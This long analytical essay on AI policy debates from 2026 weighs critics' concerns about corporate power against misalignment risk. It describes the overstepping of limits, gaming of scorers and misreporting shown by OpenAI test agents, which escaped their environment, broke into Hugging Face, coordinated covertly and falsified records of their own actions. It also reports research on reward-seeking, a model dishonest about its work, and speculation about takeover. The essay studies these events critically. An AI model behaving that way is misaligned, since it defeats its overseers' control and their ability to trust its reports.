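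How much the first argument depends on obedience can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI becomes capable enough, a 90 percent chance that it then obeys its controllers, and a 10 percent chance that somebody then uses it to seize power. The chance that a human seizes power this way is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 7.2 percent. If the chance of obedience is only 30 percent, the result falls to 2.4 percent.

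The world is no safer in the second case, because capable AI that disobeys is much more likely. If such AI had a 20 percent chance of seizing power for itself, the risk of an AI takeover would rise from 1.6 percent to 11.2 percent. With these numbers, humans are the bigger danger only if the chance that AI obeys is above two-thirds.

Forethought's version is less sensitive. If disobedient AI hides its disobedience well enough to help a plotter half the time, the chance of an attempted coup backed by working AI drops only from 7.6 percent to 5.2 percent, though the plotter might not stay in charge for long. In reality the factors also affect each other, since a general who has seen robots disobey may decide not to risk a coup.

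The critics' case against a nurse-staffing app can also be illustrated with invented numbers. If there is a 0.7 chance that a hospital chain adopts the app and a 0.6 chance that no law or union stops it from pushing down wages, the chance of harm is 42 percent. The app only has to work roughly as the hospital wants, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether a far more capable future AI will obey its developers.

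Some of the remedies overlap. Buying from several suppliers would make a coup harder, and the AI Now Institute would welcome it too. But Forethought wants companies to share powerful AI with many independent groups, while the AI Now Institute thinks nobody can fight tech oligarchy without rejecting the industry's current path toward large-scale AI. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a wider conflict. Some dangers call for tighter control, such as restricting the best models to trusted parties, while concentration of power calls for spreading AI widely, and a government can't do both with the same model.

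### Would hard alignment change the critics' case?

If the critics feared corporate power because they believed alignment was easy, they should fear it less given proof that alignment is very hard and more given proof that it is easy.

Of these critics, the AI Now Institute comes closest to saying whether its case depends on alignment being easy. It says that its case holds whether or not the technology works well. That statement is about performance, so applying it to alignment takes a small inference, which the rest of the text supports. The institute says that people should stop asking whether ChatGPT is useful and ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. Hard alignment would undermine only its passing remark about who would control AGI.

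Whether Gebru's and Whittaker's criticisms depend on alignment being hard has to be inferred from their arguments on other subjects. Whittaker objects to AI agents because they need access to people's messages and bank cards. An agent that obeys its developer perfectly would still have that access, and one that disobeys might also leak the messages. Gebru thinks nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. If alignment proved easy, she would lose that complaint, but her objections to regulatory capture and the treatment of data workers would stand. If it proved hard, that would weaken her rejection of misalignment risk but not her case against the companies.

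Bender and Hanna's argument also seems to survive both outcomes, though this too is an inference. It depends more on how capable AI products are. Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, which John McCarthy and three colleagues needed in the 1950s to group different problems together and appeal to a funder. The accusation that companies gain power by overselling their products would weaken if the products did what the companies promised. The companies would still be powerful, but Bender and Hanna would need another explanation for that power.

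Narayanan and Kapoor are the exception, because they rank concentrated power above catastrophe only on the assumption that people can control AI by ordinary means. Proof that models are hard to align would not weaken their argument much, since those means work from outside the model. If the outside controls failed too, they would lose the basis for their ranking and for much of their case for making powerful models widely available.

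*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the belief that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong," but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, partly because strong defenses matter even more if AI isn't normal. It also argues that the United States should keep control of the technology's direction, which would not ease concerns about the power of the American state.

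If alignment is hard, the critics' case could even be stronger. A government that feared losing control of AI might license only a few companies, which would then have the market to themselves. Weak institutions would also matter more. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations can erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to their existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misalignment, but admit that it needs more research. On that view, anyone who thinks alignment is hard has an extra reason to care about corporate power now.

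The test shows only what an argument depends on, and people can hold a view for reasons they never wrote down. Still, Pope's fear of machines that obey would lose most of its basis if machines turned out not to obey, while the concerns of Gebru, Whittaker and the AI Now Institute would not.

### Can weak AI concentrate power?

A skeptic might say that the critics contradict themselves by calling AI mostly hype while warning about the power of the companies selling it. If AI is mostly hype, those companies should be heading for bankruptcy, and nobody needs to fear them.

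But investors fund companies long before their products work. In 2025 the AI Now Institute pointed out that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and was valued at $300 billion. Such a company can use investors' money to buy up chips, hire the best researchers and pay lobbyists.

A city may also keep a contract for a system that works badly. Once it has moved its benefits office onto one supplier's system and let its experienced staff go, it can't easily return to the old way. The supplier then has power over the city, partly because the project went wrong.

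An agency gains power over people by deploying an AI system, and the system's mistakes can add to that power if nobody can appeal them. For example, immigration officers can detain someone on a false match from their face recognition app. Their authority comes from the law, so they would keep it even if the app were much less accurate.

This reply works for the kinds of power the critics describe, but it has limits. Companies funded on the strength of a promise can lose that funding. Investors valued the office-rental company WeWork at $47 billion in early 2019, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. The AI Now Institute itself calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption." A weak AI system also could not replace an army. So the critics can consistently say that AI is overrated and that its sellers are dangerous, as long as they mean the power of a monopolist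 or a careless police force, and not that of a dictator who no longer needs other people's cooperation.

### What if AI becomes very strong?

A more serious problem is that the critics have low expectations of what AI will be able to do. If they are wrong, they may be underestimating the danger of corporate power that they warn about.

*Toward AI Realism*, an essay in the left-wing journal Spectre, complains of "AI debunkers" who are annoyed by the whole conversation and treat AI as a "nothingburger." *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, by another writer on the left, takes the possibility of highly capable AI seriously. It considers what would happen if a model could do most of a human worker's tasks for a few dollars a day. Each copy would be so profitable that companies would run as many as they could, perhaps billions. At $5 a day, a thousand digital workers would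 cost about $1.8 million a year, less than many companies pay a single executive.

The critics' remedies would be less effective in such a world. Hollywood's writers won their contract in 2023, after a 148-day strike, because the studios couldn't make new shows without them. If a studio had software that wrote scripts audiences liked just as much, a strike of any length would only have saved it the writers' wages. Unions, whistleblowers and employee protests like the one at Google in 2018 all depend on employers needing people. Critics who count on them are assuming, often without saying so, that AI will stay too weak to replace most workers.

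Their partial answer is that limits on corporate power are easier to impose before the companies become that strong. A rule that stopped cloud companies from also owning the leading models would help now, and would later keep any one of them from commanding a billion digital workers alone. Antitrust law is therefore worth enforcing even without a forecast about AI. Müller and Spielkamp call more generally for decisions that leave behind institutions able to face whatever happens.

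A country could break up every technology giant and still buy robot soldiers that put the president's orders above the law. The critics have written a great deal about what military AI does to people abroad, and much less about who could use it against a parliament at home. Their proposals hardly mention audits for hidden loyalties. That is understandable if they think AI has no loyalties, but software can contain an executive's hidden instructions whether or not it has a mind.

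The objection applies less to Narayanan, who, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, expects AI to make most of the decisions that someone like Tim Cook, Apple's longtime chief executive, has made. The post asks what would then be left for human brains to do, and whether "normal" is still the right word. If AI did make most of a company's decisions, the few that people kept for themselves would matter enormously, and so would who those people were.

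## July to September 2026: AI agents attack a company and critics blame negligence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Seventeen months earlier, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face had warned that fully autonomous agents could override human control.

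The attack did limited damage, but its scale was more alarming. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a small set of internal datasets, and it found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from advanced AI, to examine what the agents had done. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two groups found 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI didn't notice for a week. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

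### Khlaaf's explanation

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, disagrees with the many headlines that said the agents had "gone rogue." She is a former OpenAI safety engineer and has audited nuclear power plants. In a September interview for PBS, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that the agents were only pursuing the objective OpenAI had trained them on. She said the company had built models that could attack computer systems, trained them to collaborate, given them an impossible task and then acted surprised.

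She also blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic safeguards. In her view, talk of rogue machines suits the company because it excuses the neglect and makes the models look unstoppable. She said that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident," as quoted by the AI Now Institute.

Khlaaf thinks people can lose control of a machine that has no intentions. She told PBS that people could build AI, like any other technology, in a way that led to a runaway catastrophe. When a nuclear reaction gets out of control, as at Chernobyl, nobody concludes that the reactor was superintelligent. "It means it's because we were negligent," she said. Bender and Maréchal had also denied that AI has intentions, but they used the point to steer the conversation away from loss of control.

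Khlaaf wants governments to require independent audits, as they do in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Companies would not choose their auditors or decide what the auditors see, and the audits would cover company practices as well as models. Khlaaf said she had called for nuclear-level regulation while she was at OpenAI. She told colleagues that she didn't believe their predictions of catastrophe, but that anyone who did should want regulation that strict.

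### What were the agents trying to do?

Several computer scientists agreed with Khlaaf that the agents had not rebelled. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University compared them to a dog whose owner tells it to fetch a ball and leaves the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London called the attack "specification gaming," a problem that researchers have documented for years.

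Alignment researchers consider specification gaming one of the main forms of misalignment, and the program that circled in one spot instead of finishing its boat race is a standard example of both. OpenAI's explanation is also close to Khlaaf's. In its technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for behavior so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the agents had no malicious goals. He said that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. So part of this dispute is about words. Khlaaf objects to saying that the agents went rogue, schemed or cheated, but alignment researchers would call the behavior she describes misalignment.

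The rest of the dispute is about which objective the agents were pursuing. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and use security flaws. According to METR and Redwood, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the required answers without solving the problems. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool it. They were trying to pass the test, whereas OpenAI wanted to find out whether they could solve the problems.

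The agents gained nothing by it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that the company's version of the scorer didn't check how agents had found their answers. The agents had read online about a stricter version.

Some agents that came across the plan refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. This is a problem for Khlaaf's explanation that "they did what OpenAI trained them to do." The same could be said of the agents that refused, and of every other trained system, including those that behave well, so no one could have used the explanation to predict which agents would attack.

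Khlaaf also suspects that the agents' messages, some of which were about sacrifice for the group, imitate hackers' message boards from the early 2000s that were in the training data. That may well be right, though where the agents got the idea made little difference to Hugging Face. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, had already responded to a similar suggestion in July in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He argued that if AI systems act out the stories they learn from, people should worry more, not less.

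### Learning to please the grader

Research from the same month suggests how training can produce this kind of behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

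As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell by watching the model whether it has learned to do what they want or whatever earns a reward. The same is true of Sam Marks's thumbs-up button.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents that said the reverse. Then they gave both copies a job that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. This is how often they broke it:

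| | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. When the later version had learned that honesty would score well, it kept its promise nearly every time, so a developer who tested it under those conditions would have thought it trustworthy.

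Nobody outside the laboratory used these versions of o3, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. Rates from such experiments are rough because the researchers set out to find failures, as Anthropic warns about its own. But OpenAI wasn't looking for misbehavior when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the agents were preoccupied with the scorer then too.

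Khlaaf is therefore right that the company's training produced the behavior, but that doesn't mean the company wanted it. The experiment suggests that more training of this kind can move a model's behavior further from what its developer wants.

### Nine weeks of warnings

Nobody has to choose between blaming OpenAI and calling its agents misaligned. The case for blame is strong, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, put together a timeline from the company's disclosures:

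| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | Did not shut anything down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Another alert showed that agents had broken into an internal service | Made partial repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
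| July 10–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | An alert led staff to discover their own agents' part in the attack | Began stopping the tests, but found the last active copy only on July 29 |

Khlaaf told PBS that OpenAI had run the agents with no monitoring. That isn't quite right, since a tool had flagged a problem two weeks before the attack, but this does little to defend the company because its staff had the warning and carried on.

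In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) explains how this could happen without anyone being especially reckless. Different teams saw different parts of the problem. An agent's behavior looked like an odd test result to a researcher and a faulty service to an engineer. The people who led the repairs in early July didn't know that the message board existed. Each repair at OpenAI became a reason to continue, and Singh compares the decision to resume with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, in which NASA's staff accepted one technical problem after another because earlier ones had turned out to be manageable.

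Nguyen and colleagues think the word "misaligned" helps OpenAI escape liability. They want investigators to begin with what managers decided, because beginning with why the model behaved as it did would let OpenAI present the attack as a strange new event that nobody could have foreseen. This is sensible advice for a prosecutor, but the word could just as easily hurt OpenAI. A company has a weaker excuse if it knew about the danger, just as a dog's owner does if the dog is known to bite. OpenAI's researchers published the boat race example in 2016, so the company had known for ten years that trained systems can increase their scores in ways their developers don't want. It also admits that training had reinforced earlier attempts by its agents to tamper with their surroundings.

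Newton made the general point in July that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. He was less fair in treating objections to this as "invitations to stop thinking about AI." That may describe the people who told him on Bluesky that the attack was a marketing stunt, but not Khlaaf, who wants AI companies regulated like nuclear plants.

Khlaaf complained that a lone security researcher who had let something similar loose would be in a lot of trouble, while OpenAI was being let off. By November the company faced inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the FTC and several state attorneys general. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that an advocacy group had also sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction rather than damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely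 without merit."

### Would the basics have been enough?

Khlaaf's claim that good engineering would have prevented the attack is the easiest of the three to test, and OpenAI supplied much of the evidence for it. The company ran this test without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It later measured how readily a model would break into other systems during the same kind of test, and found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has software that reads its models' written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of trouble, but it was not using that software on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

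Outside experts mostly agreed. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world completely. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI quickly added monitoring and isolation and paused the training of new models for two weeks. It could probably have made many of these August changes in May.

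"Perfectly" is still too strong. OpenAI had improved its monitoring software with hindsight from the investigation, so the version it had in July might have missed more. An alert also achieves nothing if the person who receives it lets the test continue, as happened in June. A hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to the 700 attackers, would still leave seven, and one agent's request for help had been enough to get the message board going again.

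Later in the interview, Khlaaf herself gave a reason for doubt. Speaking of hackers who work for governments, she said that security experts think in terms of "not if, but when," because a determined attacker can probably get into any system. The same should apply to a determined attacker who is already inside and trying to get out. The comparison with nuclear power is weakest here, because a reactor doesn't search its containment building for cracks. OpenAI had tested its barriers, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen told Live Science that containment becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at this kind of work.

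A company can at least disconnect a test from the internet, but it can't disconnect most of the agents it sells. An agent that arranges dinner needs the customer's messages and bank card, and a coding agent often has to download other people's software. For those products the company has to rely on monitoring, limited permissions and, to some extent, the model behaving well.

OpenAI had tightened its requirements and put more work into alignment training, and it was about to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had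 and hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

This evidence supports both sides. OpenAI caught the problem in testing and never released the model to the public, which is how Khlaaf thinks engineering should work. But this model behaved worse in two respects that had mattered in July, even though the company was trying harder than before to make its models behave well. Precautions can stop a misaligned model from doing damage without making it aligned, so Khlaaf's claim holds up much better for preventing damage than for misalignment.

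### Who should investigate?

OpenAI both ran the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and decided what to do about the results. Khlaaf's case for compulsory audits doesn't depend on who is right about misalignment, and the review by METR and Redwood shows why. OpenAI invited them and asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out the warnings in May and June. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Aviation investigators don't need an airline's goodwill to investigate its next crash, but METR relies on developers to invite it back. According to Singh, METR acknowledged that concern about this had influenced some judgments in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

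An auditor who looked only at a company's procedures would also miss what its model had learned. The later version of o3 would have passed an honesty test if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Somebody has to examine the model as well as check whether the staff answered their alerts, and the alignment researchers whose conclusions Khlaaf distrusts have the most practice at finding out what models have learned.

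### Halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators on the METR and Redwood review, drew a far more alarming conclusion from the same events. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen from AI systems six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. She later explained that she expected that within about six months agents would be able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, which might grow into a takeover.

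When the PBS interviewer read her the quotation, Khlaaf said she completely disagreed. She objected that METR had the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs, and had speculated from too little evidence. The objection has some merit, because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts. It is weaker against the findings about what the agents did, since OpenAI had its own records and reached much the same conclusions.

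Cotra's percentage is an impression, and nobody knows how much a takeover would require. But she had reasons for it. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately had cooperated for days, and some had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. However, they did this to fool a scoring program, often got in each other's way, and showed little sign of planning to keep what they had gained.

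The agents pursued aims that OpenAI had not intended, but misalignment risk also requires that developers cannot correct the system. OpenAI did stop the agents, ten days after it learned about them. Nguyen and colleagues write, correctly, that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled, but OpenAI did not control them for nine weeks.

### Controllable, but not controlled

Khlaaf made a similar claim to PBS: "these are computing systems. We control them and we build them." The second sentence is false as a description of OpenAI in early July. In the context of the interview, it means that people can control AI if they make the effort, and that companies don't because safeguards are slow and expensive and the penalties for skipping them are small.

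Khlaaf's view differs from the easy-alignment argument, though both hold that AI can be controlled. The easy-alignment argument assumes that AI systems obey, so it gives no reason to expect an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI intended. On Khlaaf's view, if companies build systems that can do serious damage and skimp on containing them, some of those systems will do damage that nobody ordered, and more capable ones will do more of it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said that their own AI systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

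Accidents at careless companies fit both Khlaaf's explanation and the view that alignment is hard. If agents escaped from a company that had taken every precaution she recommends, that would favor the second view. OpenAI's case doesn't show which is right, because by its own account the company had left out several of those precautions.

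## September to December 2026: extinction warnings, capture and a divided left

On September 8, 2026, while OpenAI was still answering for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. On X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon added that this was not a "marketing stunt," evidently expecting people to think it was.

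Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems, a position the AI Now Institute has argued for years.

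Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." The percentage is a personal guess with no track record to support it. His remark about the plan is better evidence, because he would know if Anthropic had one.

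On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote, in a passage that CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026) quotes. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm that takes over the entire internet. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) sets out his plan:

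- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including desks, badges and laptops.
- The US government might waive antitrust law so that companies could agree on safety standards.
- Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies didn't speed up while American ones slowed down.

Anthropic said it would admit evaluators regardless of what the others did. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." More than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

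Seventeen days later, President Trump and the heads of the biggest AI companies signed a set of voluntary standards at the White House. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors," who would check whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways," according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

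The auditors would check only whether AI is aligned with its designers, so they could still pass hiring software that marks down people who took a year off to care for a parent.

### The critics' reply

Gebru responded on Democracy Now! on October 1, shortly after winning a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel." She said Musk, Altman and Amodei should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but were instead "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent." Truthout's version of the interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), introduces it with the phrase "a ploy for regulatory capture." Gebru instead proposed holding the companies liable under existing law. Former FTC chair Lina Khan had also called in September for enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must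 Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

Gebru complained that the companies' products don't work properly. Someone who thought alignment was easy would instead have answered Hubinger by saying that the companies already know how to make AI obey.

The charge of capture combines the claims that extinction warnings advertise a company's product, win it favorable rules, and shift blame from the company to the machine. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

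### Do the warnings sell AI?

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps its sellers. Suppose a startup claims that its software can tell from employees' typing who is about to quit. A columnist warns that bosses can now read minds, and the startup quotes the column to its next customer. The software is barely better than guessing, but neither the startup nor the columnist had a reason to check.

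Vinsel was thinking largely of writers who believed social media companies' boasts about how well they could manipulate their users. So criti-hype is a risk for critics of surveillance as well as for people who fear extinction. The accusation is also fair only if the technology is weaker than the warning suggests. Coxon's prediction that AI will soon be able to "hack anything" probably goes too far. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so by September the sellers' claims about hacking had some basis.

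The companies did have a financial reason to make their products sound powerful, and saying that a product could take over the internet does that. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and investors might value them at hundreds of billions of dollars.

But investors don't seem to have taken the warnings as good news. AI shares fell that week, as Lennard (2026) concedes in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an essay attacking the executives. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days later, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good. The warnings may not have caused either result, but few advertisers would want such results after a campaign.

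In an AlgorithmWatch article, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with other dangerous industries. Cigarette makers asked for more research before any regulation, and the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe. Kayser-Bril concludes that AI companies have found a radically new strategy. The comparison equally supports the conclusion that frightening people is usually bad for business, since the nuclear industry, whose product really can cause a catastrophe, has always avoided doing so.

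Lennard argues that talk of extinction is convenient for executives whatever they believe, because it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. Her argument doesn't depend on the claim that such talk is advertising. It repeats the charge that extinction talk is a distraction, and the evidence for that charge is no better than it was in 2023.

### Do the warnings win favorable rules?

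Critics have accused AI companies of seeking two kinds of regulation they could profit from. One is strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and the other is rules so weak that the companies more or less regulate themselves.

The first accusation was common in May 2023, when Altman asked Congress to create an agency to license powerful AI. But OpenAI's later lobbying doesn't fit it well. A company that had predicted catastrophe in order to get regulated would be unlikely to oppose a bill to prevent catastrophes, yet in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed. That bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, so it would have burdened these companies and spared most startups.

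This record fits Gebru's accusation much better, since she thinks the companies want to police themselves. The White House accord fits it too. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who attended the meeting, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president. But the warnings may have had little to do with the accord's weakness. Two weeks earlier, according to the Associated Press, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and an administration with that view would probably have offered voluntary rules anyway.

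Anthropic seemed to be the exception. It had cautiously supported the California bill after amendments, and in 2025 Amodei had publicly opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, though he was open to a federal standard that would replace them. In early 2026 the company gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety laws. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had put money into a rival committee that opposes such candidates.

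On October 16, Politico published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the results.

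The word "imminent" makes it much harder for officials to block a model. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. To block OpenAI's model afterward, officials would have had to show a court that something much worse was about to happen. By the time a danger is that obvious, a model may already have escaped its developer's control, and a court order would be of little use.

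The draft would also override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic called that part "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said in a statement that the draft had gone to only a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language yet. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who considers extinction a serious risk, accepts that a company's draft won't contain everything it wants, but objects that this one would be a bad starting point for a compromise.

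Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. He argues that the draft might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. In his account of how the capture could work, warnings make Congress eager to pass something, a company has a mild bill ready, and members feel they have dealt with AI once it passes.

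The best evidence for Gebru's charge is that a company which had called for slowing the whole industry was also circulating terms that suited its own business. But the angriest objections came from people who fear extinction. If talk of extinction were only a lobbying tool, the people most committed to it would not have attacked the result.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and antitrust advocate, lists AI companies' requests for immunity from laws against collusion, a special regulator for AI alone and an end to state laws. She says each would free the companies from laws that bind everyone else. Amodei's antitrust waiver falls under the first request. He has a real reason to want it, since companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law, but a cartel would also want such a waiver.

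However, the industry does not usually appeal to fear of AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a FAccT paper by Abeba Birhane, Riccardo Angius and colleagues, classifies how AI companies and governments bend rules in the companies' favor. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape and that the national interest is at stake. Birhane and colleagues are themselves critics and call capture an emergency. Their count suggests that companies mostly win favorable rules by promising growth and warning about China, as oil companies and banks might, though it can't show which arguments persuade legislators.

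### Do the warnings shift the blame?

In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), Atal Ahmadzai argues that talk of AI "going rogue" continues a long tradition of obscuring who is responsible for what companies do. Courts and governments gave companies the legal status of persons, which made it harder to hold the people behind them to account. Now, he says, companies describe their software as an agent with its own plans so that nobody asks about the safeguards they left out.

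Companies do benefit when a headline blames the machine, but nobody can sue software, so anyone who loses money when an AI agent breaks into their computers will sue the company that ran it. Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, says publicly in his post that the company has no plan for controlling the systems it hopes to build. That statement would help people suing Anthropic, so a company that wanted to escape liability would do better to keep its staff from making such statements.

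Congress could also settle the question of liability directly. In December 2026, Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" reported on a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so blaming the model would not be a defense.

Existing law does some of this, but slowly. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle accusations by 47 states and other jurisdictions that it had designed addictive products for children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that nobody should rely on fines or lawsuits after the harm is done, and called for rules that reach "the root cause of the business model." Her emphasis therefore differs from Gebru's.

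### What a motive can tell us

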